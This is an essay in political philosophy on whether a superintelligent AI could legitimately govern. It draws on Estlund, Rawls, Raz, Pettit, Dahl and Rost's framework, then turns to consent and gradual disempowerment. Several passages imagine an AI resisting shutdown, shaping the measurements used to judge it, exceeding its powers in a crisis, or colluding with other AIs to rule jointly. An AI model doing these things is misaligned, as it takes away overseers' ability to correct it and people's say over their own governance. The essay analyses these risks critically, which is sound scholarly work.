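Hardly anyone has consented to the government they live under, since most people are born under it. Many philosophers still think a decent government may tax people and make them obey its courts. A superintelligence might likewise have a right to run an arrangement that nobody had agreed to, perhaps even one that nobody could understand.

*Democratic Authority* (Estlund 2008) distinguishes a ruler's authority from its legitimacy. A ruler can have power without either, as a gang can. Authority is the power to create moral duties by giving commands. If a state has authority, a citizen ought to pay a new tax because the state has told her to. A state has legitimacy if the process behind its commands makes it permissible to issue and enforce them, for instance by jailing her if she doesn't pay.

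### Being right and being in charge

Estlund argues that making better decisions than other people does not by itself give someone the right to rule them. He calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy" and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Nobody holds a vote on how to treat a heart attack, but Estlund replies that a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent, not her expertise. *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority* (Cyr, 2019) similarly separates theoretical authorities, which give people reasons to believe something, from practical ones, which give them reasons to act. For example, a weather forecaster who tells a captain that a storm is coming is a theoretical authority, while the harbourmaster, who alone can close the port, is a practical one.

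Estlund accepts that some people do know better, but he doesn't think this justifies ruling those who can reasonably doubt it. Suppose the pope really does know God's will. Estlund thinks a government still may not coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because a person can reasonably be an atheist even if atheism is false. He thinks a justification for ruling people has to be acceptable from every point of view that isn't disqualified. He disqualifies Nazi views, but not every mistaken view, and he leaves the exact boundary open.

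By this standard, a superintelligence would gain no authority merely by being wiser. People could admit it was better at medicine and still doubt its judgment about how they should live. Those doubts might be harder to defend after it had been right for fifty years. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund discusses Aristotle's view that a large group that includes the wisest citizens will often decide better than the wisest alone. Aristotle made an exception for a person so much wiser than everyone else that consulting the others would add nothing, and he thought such a person should rule. It is hard to name a human who fits this description, but a superintelligence might.

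In the same essay, Estlund grants that education helps people to rule wisely, but points out that educated people might share a bias, such as racism, that cancels the benefit. A doubter could likewise accept that intelligence improves decisions but still suspect that the AI's training had given it a bias that outweighed the improvement. This suspicion would be hard to call unreasonable if a single company had trained the AI.

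### Reasons that every citizen can assess

John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. On such matters, officials have to use public reason, giving reasons that all reasonable citizens can assess and accept. A minister could defend a voting law by saying that it will prevent fraud, because her opponents can investigate that claim, but not by saying that an angel dictated it.

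How a superintelligence would do on this test depends on why people cannot follow it. *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes opacity from incomprehensibility. Reasoning is opaque if people can't see it but could follow it if shown, and incomprehensible if they couldn't follow it even with full access. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep using COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, although its developer treated the method as a trade secret. The court required that judges be warned about the program's limitations. COMPAS was only opaque, because it used a simple statistical model that an expert could have explained if the company had released it.

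A well-meaning superintelligence could make itself less opaque by publishing its reasoning and helping researchers read it. This would not help with reasoning that people were unable to understand, so the AI would either fail the test or have to limit itself to plans people could follow.

Defenders of rule by an AI could answer that Rawls applied public reason to constitutional essentials and questions of basic justice, not to every decision. Citizens might all accept a constitution that let an AI manage the response to epidemics, for reasons they could follow, and then obey its orders without understanding each one. This seems a fair reply when the AI's role is narrow, though people would still need a way to tell whether it was keeping to that role. The reply would not cover an arrangement that reshaped people's basic rights.

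The philosopher Seth Lazar thinks that, with rare exceptions, those in power can rule legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf they act. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) raises the sociological concern that decisions nobody can justify in comprehensible terms look arbitrary even when they are correct, so people stop believing that the ruler has a right to make them.

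Volkov (2025) argues in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* that opacity makes rule illegitimate only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. In his view, algorithms do not seem to be subject to those constraints in the relevant sense, so the usual standards for human governments apply to them with less force. Rost cites the paper in support of his own view, but Volkov concludes that philosophers need new grounds for calling rule by algorithms illegitimate. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar premise. It argues that because language models have no moral responsibility for what they produce, people cannot hold them meaningfully accountable, which counts against letting them decide. This seems the better inference, because a ruler's inability to owe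 its subjects anything is a reason for more caution.

### Doing better by obeying

Joseph Raz offered a test for justified authority that does not require people to understand their ruler's reasoning. Its central idea, which he called the normal justification thesis, is that an authority is justified to the extent that people are more likely to do what they have good reason to do if they follow its directives than if they rely on their own judgment (Himma, *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*).

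Suppose a man with kidney disease would choose a safe meal 60 percent of the time on his own and 95 percent of the time by following a dietitian. He already has reasons to stay alive, and she helps him act on them. Raz adds that an authority's directive should replace some of a person's own reasons rather than be weighed along with them. If the man followed the dietitian only when he agreed with her, he would eat what he would have chosen anyway, and his meals would be safe only 60 percent of the time.

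A superintelligence would do better on this test than on Rawls's, because the man doesn't need to know any biochemistry. But Rost reads Raz as requiring that people be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. In Himma's statement of the thesis, authority depends on whether people in fact do better by obeying, so an AI could have authority over people who couldn't find out that it did, though the thesis would then give them little help in deciding whether to obey.

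Raz later added that authority is justified only on matters where deciding well is more important than deciding for oneself. A woman might end up with a better husband if an AI chose him, but most people would think the choice should still be hers. A large arrangement would probably include many choices like this, such as what parents teach their children.

### The kind master

The philosopher Philip Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, which means not being subject to anyone's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they use it. By this definition, a slave is unfree even if his master never gives him an order. *Digital Domination* (2025) quotes Pettit's definition of a dominating party as one that can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices another is in a position to make.

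A superintelligence would be able to interfere in nearly any choice people make. Pettit would reject the defence that an AI with thoroughly good values could not interfere "at will" because it could not bring itself to do anything cruel. In his view, a slave is no freer if his master happens to be incapable of cruelty. Pettit judges power by whether the people affected control it. He thinks a state can coerce its citizens without dominating them if they share control of it equally.

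When human institutions dominate people, the usual remedy is to reform the institutions by replacing officials or narrowing their powers. Rost argues that this remedy "loses its target" if the domination comes from the difference in ability between humans and the AI, because no reform of the rules would remove that difference. A law might authorize parliament to switch the AI off, but parliament would still need to be able to do so against an opponent that could outthink it.

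An AI that did whatever its owners wanted would not solve the problem either. *By strong default, ASI will end liberal democracy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that whoever controls a superintelligence could defeat any opposition, so even an aligned one would end the balance of power that liberal democracy depends on. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) focuses on the human officials whom algorithms might replace. When these officials disagree with one another and resist orders, they slow government down but also make tyranny harder. For example, a tax inspector can refuse to investigate the president's enemies, which a program built to follow orders probably wouldn't do.

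Some philosophers reject Pettit's definition and think a person's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, so a power that is unlikely to be used barely reduces it. On their view, people could be almost completely free under a reliably benevolent superintelligence. People would still need evidence that it was reliable, and most of that evidence might come from the AI itself.

### Power held in trust

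A trustee may manage a child's inheritance even though the child didn't choose him and cannot understand investments. The trustee must act for the child's benefit, and a court can remove him. Evan Fox-Decent argues in *Sovereignty's Promise* (2011) for the fiduciary view, which holds that a state's authority rests on a similar duty to its people, not on their consent or its superior knowledge.

This view seems to suit people who cannot understand a plan, because trustees often act for people who cannot understand the trustees' decisions. Rost calls it the most hospitable theory for AI government, but also the one that the difference in ability between AI and humans undermines most. The trust has to be revocable, and someone has to be able to assess how the trustee is doing. A judge can do this for a child, but no human judge could do it for humanity if no one could understand the plan.

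Trust law has one strict rule that requires less understanding from the judge. In the English case *Keech v Sandford* (1726), a trustee held the lease of a market for a child. The landlord refused to renew it for the child, so the trustee took the new lease for himself. The court made him hand over the lease and the profits, although he had done nothing dishonest and the child could not have had the lease. The court had to establish only that he had gained from his position, not whether he had managed the market well.

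A government could similarly forbid an AI from acquiring money, computers or legal powers through any arrangement it ran. People could check for such gains without understanding the rest of the arrangement. They might miss a gain in a form they didn't recognise, but the rule would at least cover the obvious ones.

### Dahl's case against guardians

Plato wanted philosophers to rule because he thought they knew what was good. The political scientist Robert Dahl called rule of this kind guardianship and argued against it in *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He thought guardians would need extraordinary knowledge and virtue to understand what is good and how to bring it about, and to resist using their power for themselves. No group of people has shown that it can do this.

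The argument from ignorance would fail against a superintelligence that did know better, and the argument from vice would fail if it also meant well. But people would still have to recognise such a guardian before appointing it, which would mean judging a kind of wisdom they did not have. Estlund opens *Democratic Authority* with John Stuart Mill's remark that when one of two people is wiser, "the difficulty is in ascertaining which of the two it is". Voters would face this difficulty if two companies each offered a superintelligence and said that the other's was dangerous.

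Dahl also distinguished delegating decisions from giving up control of them. A patient who follows her doctor's advice can find another doctor, whereas guardians keep the final say. If a guardian is wiser, it makes more sense to follow its advice, but people have no better reason to give up the power to stop following it. This part of Dahl's argument still holds, although an AI that people could always dismiss would be an adviser or official and not really a guardian.

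Dahl also believed that people become responsible adults partly by governing themselves, and that a guardian would take away this practice. In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by those most likely to decide correctly do not apply to AI. He develops a remaining objection, related to Dahl's, that such rule would give a people, as opposed to individuals, too little opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement. For example, a country that abolishes slavery after a long argument has achieved something it would not have achieved if an AI had abolished slavery for it.

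That is a real loss, but the slaves would have preferred the AI. The research organisation Forethought argues that handing decisions to AIs that pursue the good only has to be better than the alternative, and that without such a handover the future is likely to fall well short in many ways. By that standard, Donahue's objection is strongest where people could govern themselves tolerably well, and much weaker where their failures would kill a great many of them.

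### Mill and the "backward" societies

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill argued that society may restrict an adult's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He excluded children from this principle, along with what he called "backward states of society", whose people he compared to children. He wrote that "despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", provided that it aimed to improve them and succeeded. Liberty would apply once people could improve through free and equal discussion.

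Mill worked from 1823 until 1858 for the East India Company, which governed much of India. When Parliament decided to take over the Company's powers, he drafted the Company's petition in protest. He probably sincerely believed that Indians were not ready to govern themselves. But this judgment justified his employer's rule, and the people he judged had no say in it.

A finding that people don't understand their own interests is hard for them to overturn. If they object, the ruler can treat the objection as more evidence for the finding. The ruler also controls the schools and offices where they might show their ability, and has little reason to declare them ready. In 1892 voters in Finsbury Central, London, elected the Bombay-born Dadabhai Naoroji to the House of Commons. He could help make laws for England while Britain did not allow India its own parliament.

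Mill wanted to give educated English voters extra votes, but, as Estlund notes, he said the grounds for this must be ones that a less educated man "can comprehend". He did not ask for a similar explanation for Indians ruled by the East India Company.

A superintelligence would benefit from finding that people could not understand its plan, because it could then stop explaining it. The finding might be true, just as ants plainly cannot understand human plans, but people should not take the AI's word for it. They could require the AI to attempt an explanation first, have someone other than the AI test what they had learned, and make any finding lapse after a few years unless the test was repeated. A finding about one plan should not apply to the next.

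### Rost's assumption of comparable minds

Rost's paper, a preprint, brings several of these theories together. He is executive director of the Superintelligence Governance Institute in Portland, Oregon, and discloses this as a competing interest. No one seems to have published a reply yet.

Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", meaning that rulers and ruled have the same basic kind of mind. Rawls assumes that citizens can follow a justification, Pettit that they can tell whether interference is arbitrary, and Raz that they can assess an authority's record. Rost asks what happens to these theories when the assumption is false.

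To find out, he describes a deliberately modest arrangement in which an AI far more capable than any human institution has one defined job, such as checking whether countries are following a treaty. Human governments keep all their other powers, can suspend or replace the AI, and must renew its role at regular intervals. He also assumes that the AI at least tries to do the job. He judges the arrangement on six dimensions, each of which he first tries out on a human institution.

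| Dimension | Human example | Problem with a superintelligence | What might solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Computer-scored sentencing | Citizens cannot assess its reasons | New theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Overseers cannot evaluate its answers or performance | Technical progress |
| Corrigibility (people can correct it or shut it down) | Roman dictators | It has to accept limits that it could overcome | Technical progress, though this is contested |
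| Non-domination | The European Commission | It can interfere whatever the rules are | New theory |
| Subsidiarity (decisions stay at the lowest level that can handle them) | The EU's "yellow card" | Its role keeps growing | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Everything depends on one system | Better institutions |

The Roman example is Cincinnatus, who became dictator in 458 BC, dealt with a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks dictators gave up power partly because they lived among people who expected it and could make them regret refusing. A superintelligence might not care about its reputation, but Rost leaves open the possibility that it would accept correction willingly because it saw that human trust helped it govern.

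The "yellow card" lets national parliaments in the EU object that a proposed law should be left to individual countries. If they cast at least a third of the available votes within eight weeks, the European Commission must review the proposal, but it may still go ahead. In 2012, twelve parliaments objected to a proposed law about strikes. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support among national governments rather than the parliaments' objections.

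Limits like these would be under constant pressure if the AI were better than people at everything. Parliaments might give it one more job each year because it had done the last one well. During a war or pandemic it might exceed its powers, and people grateful for the result might approve this afterwards. It could also argue for wider powers by pointing out, correctly, that its work on treaties depended on trade and that trade depended on taxes. Each extension might be sensible, but together they could leave people with very little to decide.

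### Checks that fail together

Rost contrasts the superintelligent case with central banks to show what is special about it. Governments let central banks set interest rates because politicians are tempted to boost the economy before elections. The banks publish minutes of their meetings, their governors answer questions in parliament, and politicians decide whom to appoint next. If a governor explains himself badly, the other two checks still apply, and anyone can see whether inflation is close to its target.

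All these checks rely on people who can evaluate what the bank does, as a legislator can with the help of a few economists. If nobody could evaluate a superintelligence, published reasoning would be useless, and legislators would not know whether its answers were good or when to replace it. For the same reason, citizens would be unable to assess its justifications or contest its decisions. Rost therefore expects legitimacy, accountability and non-domination to fail together.

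Suppose three checks each have a 10 percent chance of missing a serious mistake. If they work independently, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If they all rely on a single analysis that has a 10 percent chance of missing the mistake, all three will miss it one time in ten.

Rost says that two of the failures need new theory and that better institutions cannot fix them. Philosophers would have to work out what could justify power to people who cannot follow the justification, and what it means for people to contest the decisions of something that far outperforms them. He suggests that a more permissive theory might base legitimacy on outcomes, and non-domination on constraints that hold however capable the AI is, but he does not develop such a theory.

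Rost's classification is not entirely consistent, because he puts accountability among the problems that technical progress might solve but says it fails for the same reason as legitimacy. If people cannot follow the AI's reasoning even with full access to it, better tools for reading that reasoning will not enable a legislator to judge the AI's answers. Rost partly concedes this when he says that the label may understate the problem.

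Rost's argument also depends heavily on his claim that incomprehensibility is the "expected case". He argues that an AI whose advantage comes from thinking in ways humans cannot would lose that advantage if it had to reason in human terms. But a plan can be hard to find and still easy to follow, like the answer to a crossword clue, and grandmasters did learn some of AlphaZero's ideas. An AI might get most of its advantage from searching through millions of plans, each of which people could have understood. Rost accepts that engineering might solve the problem of legitimacy if the AI's reasoning is merely opaque.

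He also overstates how much earlier thinkers ignored unequal minds. Aristotle addressed them in his exception for the supremely wise person. David Hume imagined rational creatures living among humans but too weak in body and mind to resist them, and he thought humans would owe them kindness but not, strictly speaking, justice. Hume and Rawls thought justice arises only in certain circumstances, and Arvan (2022) argues in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* that vast differences in capability would make those circumstances very hard to secure between humans and human-like AIs. In Hume's example, though, humans are the stronger party, so he had little reason to ask what the weaker creatures would think of the arrangement.

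Legal theorists may have made a similar assumption. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to write, interpret and enforce laws as well as being subject to them. This would be a problem for any theory that legal institutions are legitimate because humans made them. Kolt thinks humans and AI agents may eventually reshape the law together, and hopes this can preserve human agency. If Rost is right, humans would need to understand the law well enough to take a real part in making it.

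### Whether the conclusion is built into the premises

An obvious objection to Rost is that the ruler he judges could hardly have passed, because he defines it as beyond citizens' understanding and takes his standards from theories that require citizens to understand and contest what their rulers do. He replies that the same standards give varied results for human institutions. For instance, computer-scored sentencing partly fails on legitimacy, while central banks largely satisfy accountability.

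This reply is weak. A spelling test separates good pupils from bad ones, but a pupil who by definition cannot read is certain to fail it. Similarly, the verdict on public reason follows almost directly from Rost's description of the AI. The verdict on resilience does too, because he chose to describe a single system on which everything depends.

His better reply is to state the commitments openly and ask whether each failure is the fault of the AI or the theory. His conclusion is then conditional. People who believe that power must be justified by reasons its subjects can assess should not accept incomprehensible rule, even from a well-meaning ruler, but this argument won't satisfy those who judge governments only by their results.

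### Judging a ruler by results

Most people care about results to some extent. Despite his doubts about experts, Estlund points out that if fairness were all that mattered, a country could replace its elections with coin tosses, which are perfectly fair and much cheaper. Rost calls the appeal to results the strongest case for AI government.

People can sometimes judge results without following the reasoning. Suppose a government tries an AI's plan for clean water in twenty districts chosen at random and leaves twenty others as they were. If deaths from dirty water fall by half in the first group and hardly change in the second, the plan has probably saved lives, whether or not an engineer can explain it. The government should send its own nurses to count the deaths, because an AI that also ran the clinics could change the figures.

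Rost thinks a superintelligence would make such judgments much harder. It could change so much that nobody knew what would have happened without it, and it might foresee which measurements people would use and shape those measurements. It might also be the only party able to tell whether the measurements captured what people cared about, in which case people would lack the ability they needed to judge it independently.

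This is convincing for an arrangement that covers the whole world, because no districts would be left for comparison. It is less convincing for the water plan, because people don't need a perfect measure of wellbeing to see that fewer children are dying, and they are usually the best judges of whether they are hungry or afraid. They could still miss a harm that appeared slowly or that they had no concept for. Rost suggests confining the AI to areas where people can assess outcomes, which would allow the water plan and exclude many of the grander ones. Even there, good results would be a reason to take the AI's advice, but Estlund would still ask what gave it the authority to rule.

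### Several AIs watching one another

Rost gives his arrangement only one AI because that is the simplest case. He suggests that any workable version would need several AIs that have different aims and check one another. If one broke down or began to pursue the wrong goal, the others could take over its work or warn people.

The protection people would get from having several AIs review a plan depends on how different the AIs were. Suppose three AIs review a plan and each misses 10 percent of serious flaws. If half of the flaws each one misses fall in a blind spot that all three share, at least 5 percent of serious flaws will get past all three, which is fifty times the 0.1 percent that would if their mistakes were independent. People would therefore want different companies to build the AIs, preferably by different methods.

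Having several AIs would help less with public reason. If citizens could not follow any of the AIs' arguments, they would need some other way to choose between them when the AIs disagreed. A rival AI could still help by describing a plan's effects in familiar terms, as in the debate experiments, because citizens could at least assess that description.

Non-domination is even harder to secure. Separate branches of government protect citizens partly because citizens elect some of the people in them and can understand their disputes. AIs in a group would protect people from interference by the other AIs only while at least one of them had a reason to take the people's side. If the AIs found that they could all do better by agreeing among themselves, they would rule people jointly, and people might not be able to tell when this had begun.

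## Asking for consent before superintelligence exists

If people might not notice when a group of AIs had begun to rule them, they would do better to decide whether AIs should have that power before anyone builds such AIs. For now, everyone making the decision would be human and could follow everyone else's reasons. Humans also still control the chips, power stations and buildings that a superintelligence would need, so they can insist on conditions now that they might not be able to later.

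People asked for consent before a superintelligence exists would have to decide without knowing what it would design. They could find out who wants to build it, who would own it, how its makers would test it and what experts think could go wrong. Not knowing the designs might make the discussion fairer. For example, people who agree on rules for sharing donated organs while they are all healthy cannot tailor the rules to their own illnesses. But the owners of an AI company already know that they would probably do well if their product worked and stayed under their control.

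The best time to ask for consent is hard to identify. Voters in 1990 would have known too little about AI to give a useful answer. Voters who already relied on AI for their work, news and medical care would know much more, but they might be afraid to say no, and the AI might have influenced their views. This is a reason to ask more than once, starting before voters seem fully informed.

### Building it without asking

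Rost reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition. One of them is Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Rost lists Aguirre's essay under the title "Keep the future human: ASI without humanity's consent is theft", where ASI means artificial superintelligence. Aguirre's own subtitle is about why and how people should "close the gates" to superintelligence and what they should build instead, and does not mention consent or theft.

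*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) is mostly about loss of control, war and the concentration of power, and deals with consent more briefly. Aguirre thinks "humanity as a whole" should decide whether to build a superintelligent AI, rather than letting a race between companies and countries settle the matter by default. In a footnote, he calls it "deeply wrong" that the present discussion leaves out nearly everyone.

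The comparison with theft is still useful because people could lose their say over the future even if nobody was harmed. A burglar who invested the stolen money well and returned it with interest would still have stolen it. Aguirre similarly allows that a superintelligence might treat people well but says the future would belong to it.

Living adults have a share in deciding what happens next, but they don't own the future, much of which will belong to people who have not been born. Losing that share would therefore be more like losing a vote than losing property. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales calls this kind of loss disenfranchisement. Humanity is disenfranchised to the extent that humans lack influence over the shape of civilisation. Bales distinguishes this from domination, where an AI has illegitimate power over people, and from incapacitation, where people lose the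 ability to build good lives for themselves.

Consent would affect each of these losses differently. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the players train and who plays where. The players have agreed to this and benefit from it, so the coach has power over them without disempowering them. People who agreed to a superintelligence's rule might likewise escape domination. But if they gave it every important decision, they would still have no influence. Their consent would mean that the loss did not wrong them, just as a man who gives up his seat on a committee is not wronged by losing it.

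Aguirre also points out that if humanity lost control to AI, every government would lose control of its country. He concludes that AI companies are taking part in the potential overthrow of governments, including their own, even if they don't intend it. Citizens can object to this without a poll of all humanity, because most countries already have a procedure for changing who governs them, and a company whose AI took control would have bypassed it.

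Rost also credits the consent argument to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like present methods would kill all humans, and they call for an international ban. The title contains the complaint about consent, since one group would decide and everybody else would bear the result.

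If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the danger, consent adds little to their case. It would be wrong to build a machine that was almost certain to kill everyone, even if 60 percent of people had voted for it. Consent matters more if the chance of disaster is 5 percent and the likely benefits are large. A woman with a fatal illness might reasonably accept that gamble and her healthy neighbour might reasonably refuse it, so nobody could settle the matter just by working out the right answer and acting on it.

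### The claim that nobody could consent

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy wants a permanent ban on superintelligence. On the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), he said that a pause would not be enough, because controlling a superintelligence would require a "perpetual safety machine" that never made a mistake. He had claimed earlier, in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), that some of a superintelligence's decisions could never have an explanation that was both completely accurate and comprehensible to people.

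Someone who accepts this and believes that consent requires understanding might conclude that nobody could ever consent to a superintelligence. This claim is much stronger than Aguirre's. He objects that nobody has asked humanity, but he allows that people could one day agree to go ahead, after a global discussion and with strong guarantees of safety. On the stronger view, asking would be pointless. Even if every adult on Earth voted yes, their consent would be invalid because they would not know what they had voted for.

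The stronger claim does not follow from Yampolskiy's premise, because consent doesn't require a completely accurate explanation. Suppose a bank's AI weighs 4,000 factors before it refuses a woman a mortgage. The bank can truthfully tell her that her debts were the main reason and that she would have qualified with half as much debt. This explanation leaves out nearly all the calculation, but she can use it to decide what to do. Yampolskiy also concentrates on a superintelligence acting in new and unrestricted areas, so his argument is weaker against consenting to an AI with a narrow job.

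But the claim is more convincing if the AI has no limits. A diner who lets the chef choose knows roughly what kitchens serve. Aguirre expects a superintelligence to act for reasons people cannot grasp and towards goals they cannot conceive, so they would not know even roughly what to expect. They could say that they accepted whatever it did, but they could not tell what they had failed to consider.

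An opponent could reply that this standard would have ruled out farming and the Industrial Revolution, since nobody could have described in advance what either would lead to. Some utilitarians conclude that consent makes sense for individuals but not for whole societies, which should weigh harms and benefits instead. This doesn't settle who should do the weighing. The historical examples are also less reassuring than they look, since children who worked in British cotton mills never agreed to industrialisation, and nobody would count this in its favour. Industrialisation was at least slow enough for people to object to each effect as it appeared, by forming unions and passing laws against child labour. People might be unable to do this under a superintelligence.

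The claim that nobody could consent is a good objection to unlimited permission, but a weaker objection to permission for particular tasks under conditions that people can check. It also doesn't justify building the AI without consent, just as a patient's inability to consent to an optional operation doesn't give the surgeon the right to perform it.

### Accepting risk without unanimity

Every country permits some risks that some of its people reject. A pedestrian who hates cars still has to cross roads, and a government can approve a nuclear power station without asking each person who lives nearby. If everyone could veto any risk, people couldn't do even ordinary things such as lighting a fire.

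The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that a risk is acceptable when it belongs to a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the person exposed to it. Other people's cars endanger a pedestrian, for example, but an ambulance can reach her quickly and lorries bring her food. By this test, a company that wanted to build a superintelligence would have to predict large benefits and also show that people in poor countries would receive a fair share of them, preferably through an arrangement they could enforce.

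The comparison also assumes that a democracy has made the decision. A company that goes ahead because no law forbids it has not received a majority's permission. Even a national vote in the United States would leave out most of those affected, since Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population. The Espoo Convention of 1991 deals with a smaller version of this problem. A country planning a project, such as a nuclear power station, that is likely to cause significant environmental harm across a border must notify and consult the neighbouring country. The neighbour cannot veto the project, but it can object before building starts.

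It is unclear how large a worldwide majority would have to be. If 99 percent agreed, about 80 million people would still face a danger they had refused. Democracies sometimes force unwilling people into mortal danger, most obviously by conscripting soldiers, but governments usually defend this as necessary for the country's survival. Forcing people to risk their lives would be harder to justify if the purpose were to make others richer, and easier if the AI were the only way to stop a disaster that threatened everyone.

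Delaying superintelligence also harms people who never agreed to the delay, including those who would die before its benefits arrived. Aguirre accepts that some cures would take longer to arrive without superintelligence, which he calls a "real cost". He thinks waiting is still better, because almost everyone could enjoy the benefits later, whereas a failed attempt might kill everyone. He also expects less autonomous AI tools to provide many of the same benefits.

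Whether a delay would save lives overall may depend on how much it reduces the risk of extinction. As a rough calculation, about 60 million people die each year, out of a population of about 8 billion. If a superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it existed, which is a very generous assumption, a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of everyone alive. The delay would still save more people now living than it lost if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. If the AI would prevent only a third of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.25 points would be enough. The case for waiting is much stronger if future generations, whom extinction would prevent from existing, are also counted.

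These figures do not determine who has the right to decide. A dying man can accept a dangerous experimental drug because the main danger is to him. If the drug might also poison his neighbours, he cannot consent for them, however badly he needs the drug. But he could fairly ask them to consider his situation, and a government that imposed a delay would owe him an explanation and a serious effort to find other treatments.

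Supporters of superintelligence could also argue that people often authorise a process without knowing its results. Voters elect a parliament before they know which laws it will pass, and nobody thinks this makes every later law illegitimate. The arrangement is reasonable because a constitution limits what parliament may do and voters can elect a different parliament a few years later. A vote to build a superintelligence could have similar authority only if people could still limit or replace the system after seeing what it did.

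### Hume's sleeping passenger

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a government's territory tacitly consents to obey its laws while there. He applied this to landowners, lodgers who stay for a week, and even travellers on the highway. One could similarly argue that hundreds of millions of people have accepted where AI is going because they voluntarily use AI products.

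In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume replied to Locke's argument by asking whether a poor peasant who knew no foreign language and lived on small daily wages could really choose to leave his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping overboard and drowning. It would be absurd, Hume argued, to say that the man freely accepts the captain's authority by staying on the ship.

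The philosopher A. John Simmons later set out when silence does count as agreement. In his example, a company chairman tells his board that its next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of the usual Thursday, and asks for objections. Nobody speaks. Their silence counts as agreement because they know he is asking, have time to answer, know when that time ends, can object easily, and won't suffer badly for it.

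An ordinary chatbot user is in a very different situation. She may want help with a letter, and nobody has told her that using the chatbot will count as support for superintelligence. She has no deadline for objecting. If she cancels her subscription, the company will carry on. Her employer may also require her to use the product, and she could lose her job if she refuses. People who have never used an AI system would also be subject to a superintelligence.

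Her use of the present product does show that she finds it worth having. Some of her money may also pay for research towards superintelligence, and she might reasonably feel uneasy about that. But helping to pay for something is different from permitting it for herself, let alone for other people. Aguirre thinks most people want useful AI tools but not AI that replaces people. If he is right, sales of the tools are very weak evidence of whether the public would accept being replaced.

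David Hume compared tacit consent to government with the supposed consent of a man who was carried onto a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea. That man could at least see that he was on a ship, but as AI becomes part of more services, people might not be able to tell when refusing it has become impractical.

### Losing control by small steps

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control to AI without any AI seizing it. They think economies, governments and cultures have served people's interests partly because these systems needed people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could fill most of these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want. Each loss of influence could also make the next one harder to resist, for example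 if AI-run companies used their wealth to obtain laws that suited them.

Competition could push people to rely on AI even if nobody liked the result. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, the web version of a chapter of Aguirre's essay, describes students who use AI because other students do, and artists who use it because rivals would otherwise undercut them. It then gives the hypothetical case of a chief executive whose competitors rely on much more capable AI advisers. Her AI keeps giving good advice, and eventually her job consists of clicking to approve it.

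Suppose two companies each make a profit of 10 while humans manage both. If only one hands its management to an AI, it makes 12 and the other makes 3. If both do so, they compete more fiercely and make 6 each. Each company does better by switching, whatever the other does, since 12 is more than 10 and 6 is more than 3. So both switch and end up worse off. Each agreed to its own decision, but neither wanted the outcome or could have prevented it alone.

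The same thing could happen in government, even without a competitor. If a city gave an AI 10 percent of its officials' remaining decisions every year, the officials would make only about 12 percent of the original decisions after twenty years. The council might have discussed each change carefully and had good reasons for it, but nobody would ever have asked the residents whether they wanted an AI to make 88 percent of the city's decisions.

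One remedy would be to ask people to consent to the total transfer of control to AI, as well as to each step. A law could require a public vote before AI systems took over more than a fixed share of a city's budget, or before the city dismissed the last people able to do a job without AI. The thresholds would be somewhat arbitrary, and officials could evade them by approving whatever the AI recommended and recording the decision as their own. The law could also require officials to work without the AI occasionally as a test. If they no longer could, the city would have given up more control than its records showed.

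Bales notes that AI systems could influence civilisation indirectly by shaping what people believe and prefer. This would also make a late vote less reliable, since residents who had depended on an AI for twenty years might vote to keep it partly because of its influence. But Bales doubts that AIs will seek power insatiably, and argues that the most radical forms of human disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI. The city's problem could arise with much weaker systems, though people would then have a better chance of reversing it.

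### Petitions and polls

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable. Rost reports that more than 133,000 people have signed it and that the House of Lords debated a moratorium on superintelligence in early 2026.

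The Statement sets two separate conditions for lifting the ban, so scientific proof that the technology was safe would not be enough if the public still didn't want it. That fits the view that a harmless superintelligence could wrong people by taking away their say. But the Statement does not specify which public has to agree, how large a majority is needed, or who would measure public support. Its signatures also can't replace a vote, because people who opposed a ban had no reason to sign.

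With the Statement, the Institute released a survey of 2,000 American adults, which could include people who would never sign a petition. In it, 64 percent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should ever develop it. Only 5 percent favoured developing it as fast as possible. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about two percentage points, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

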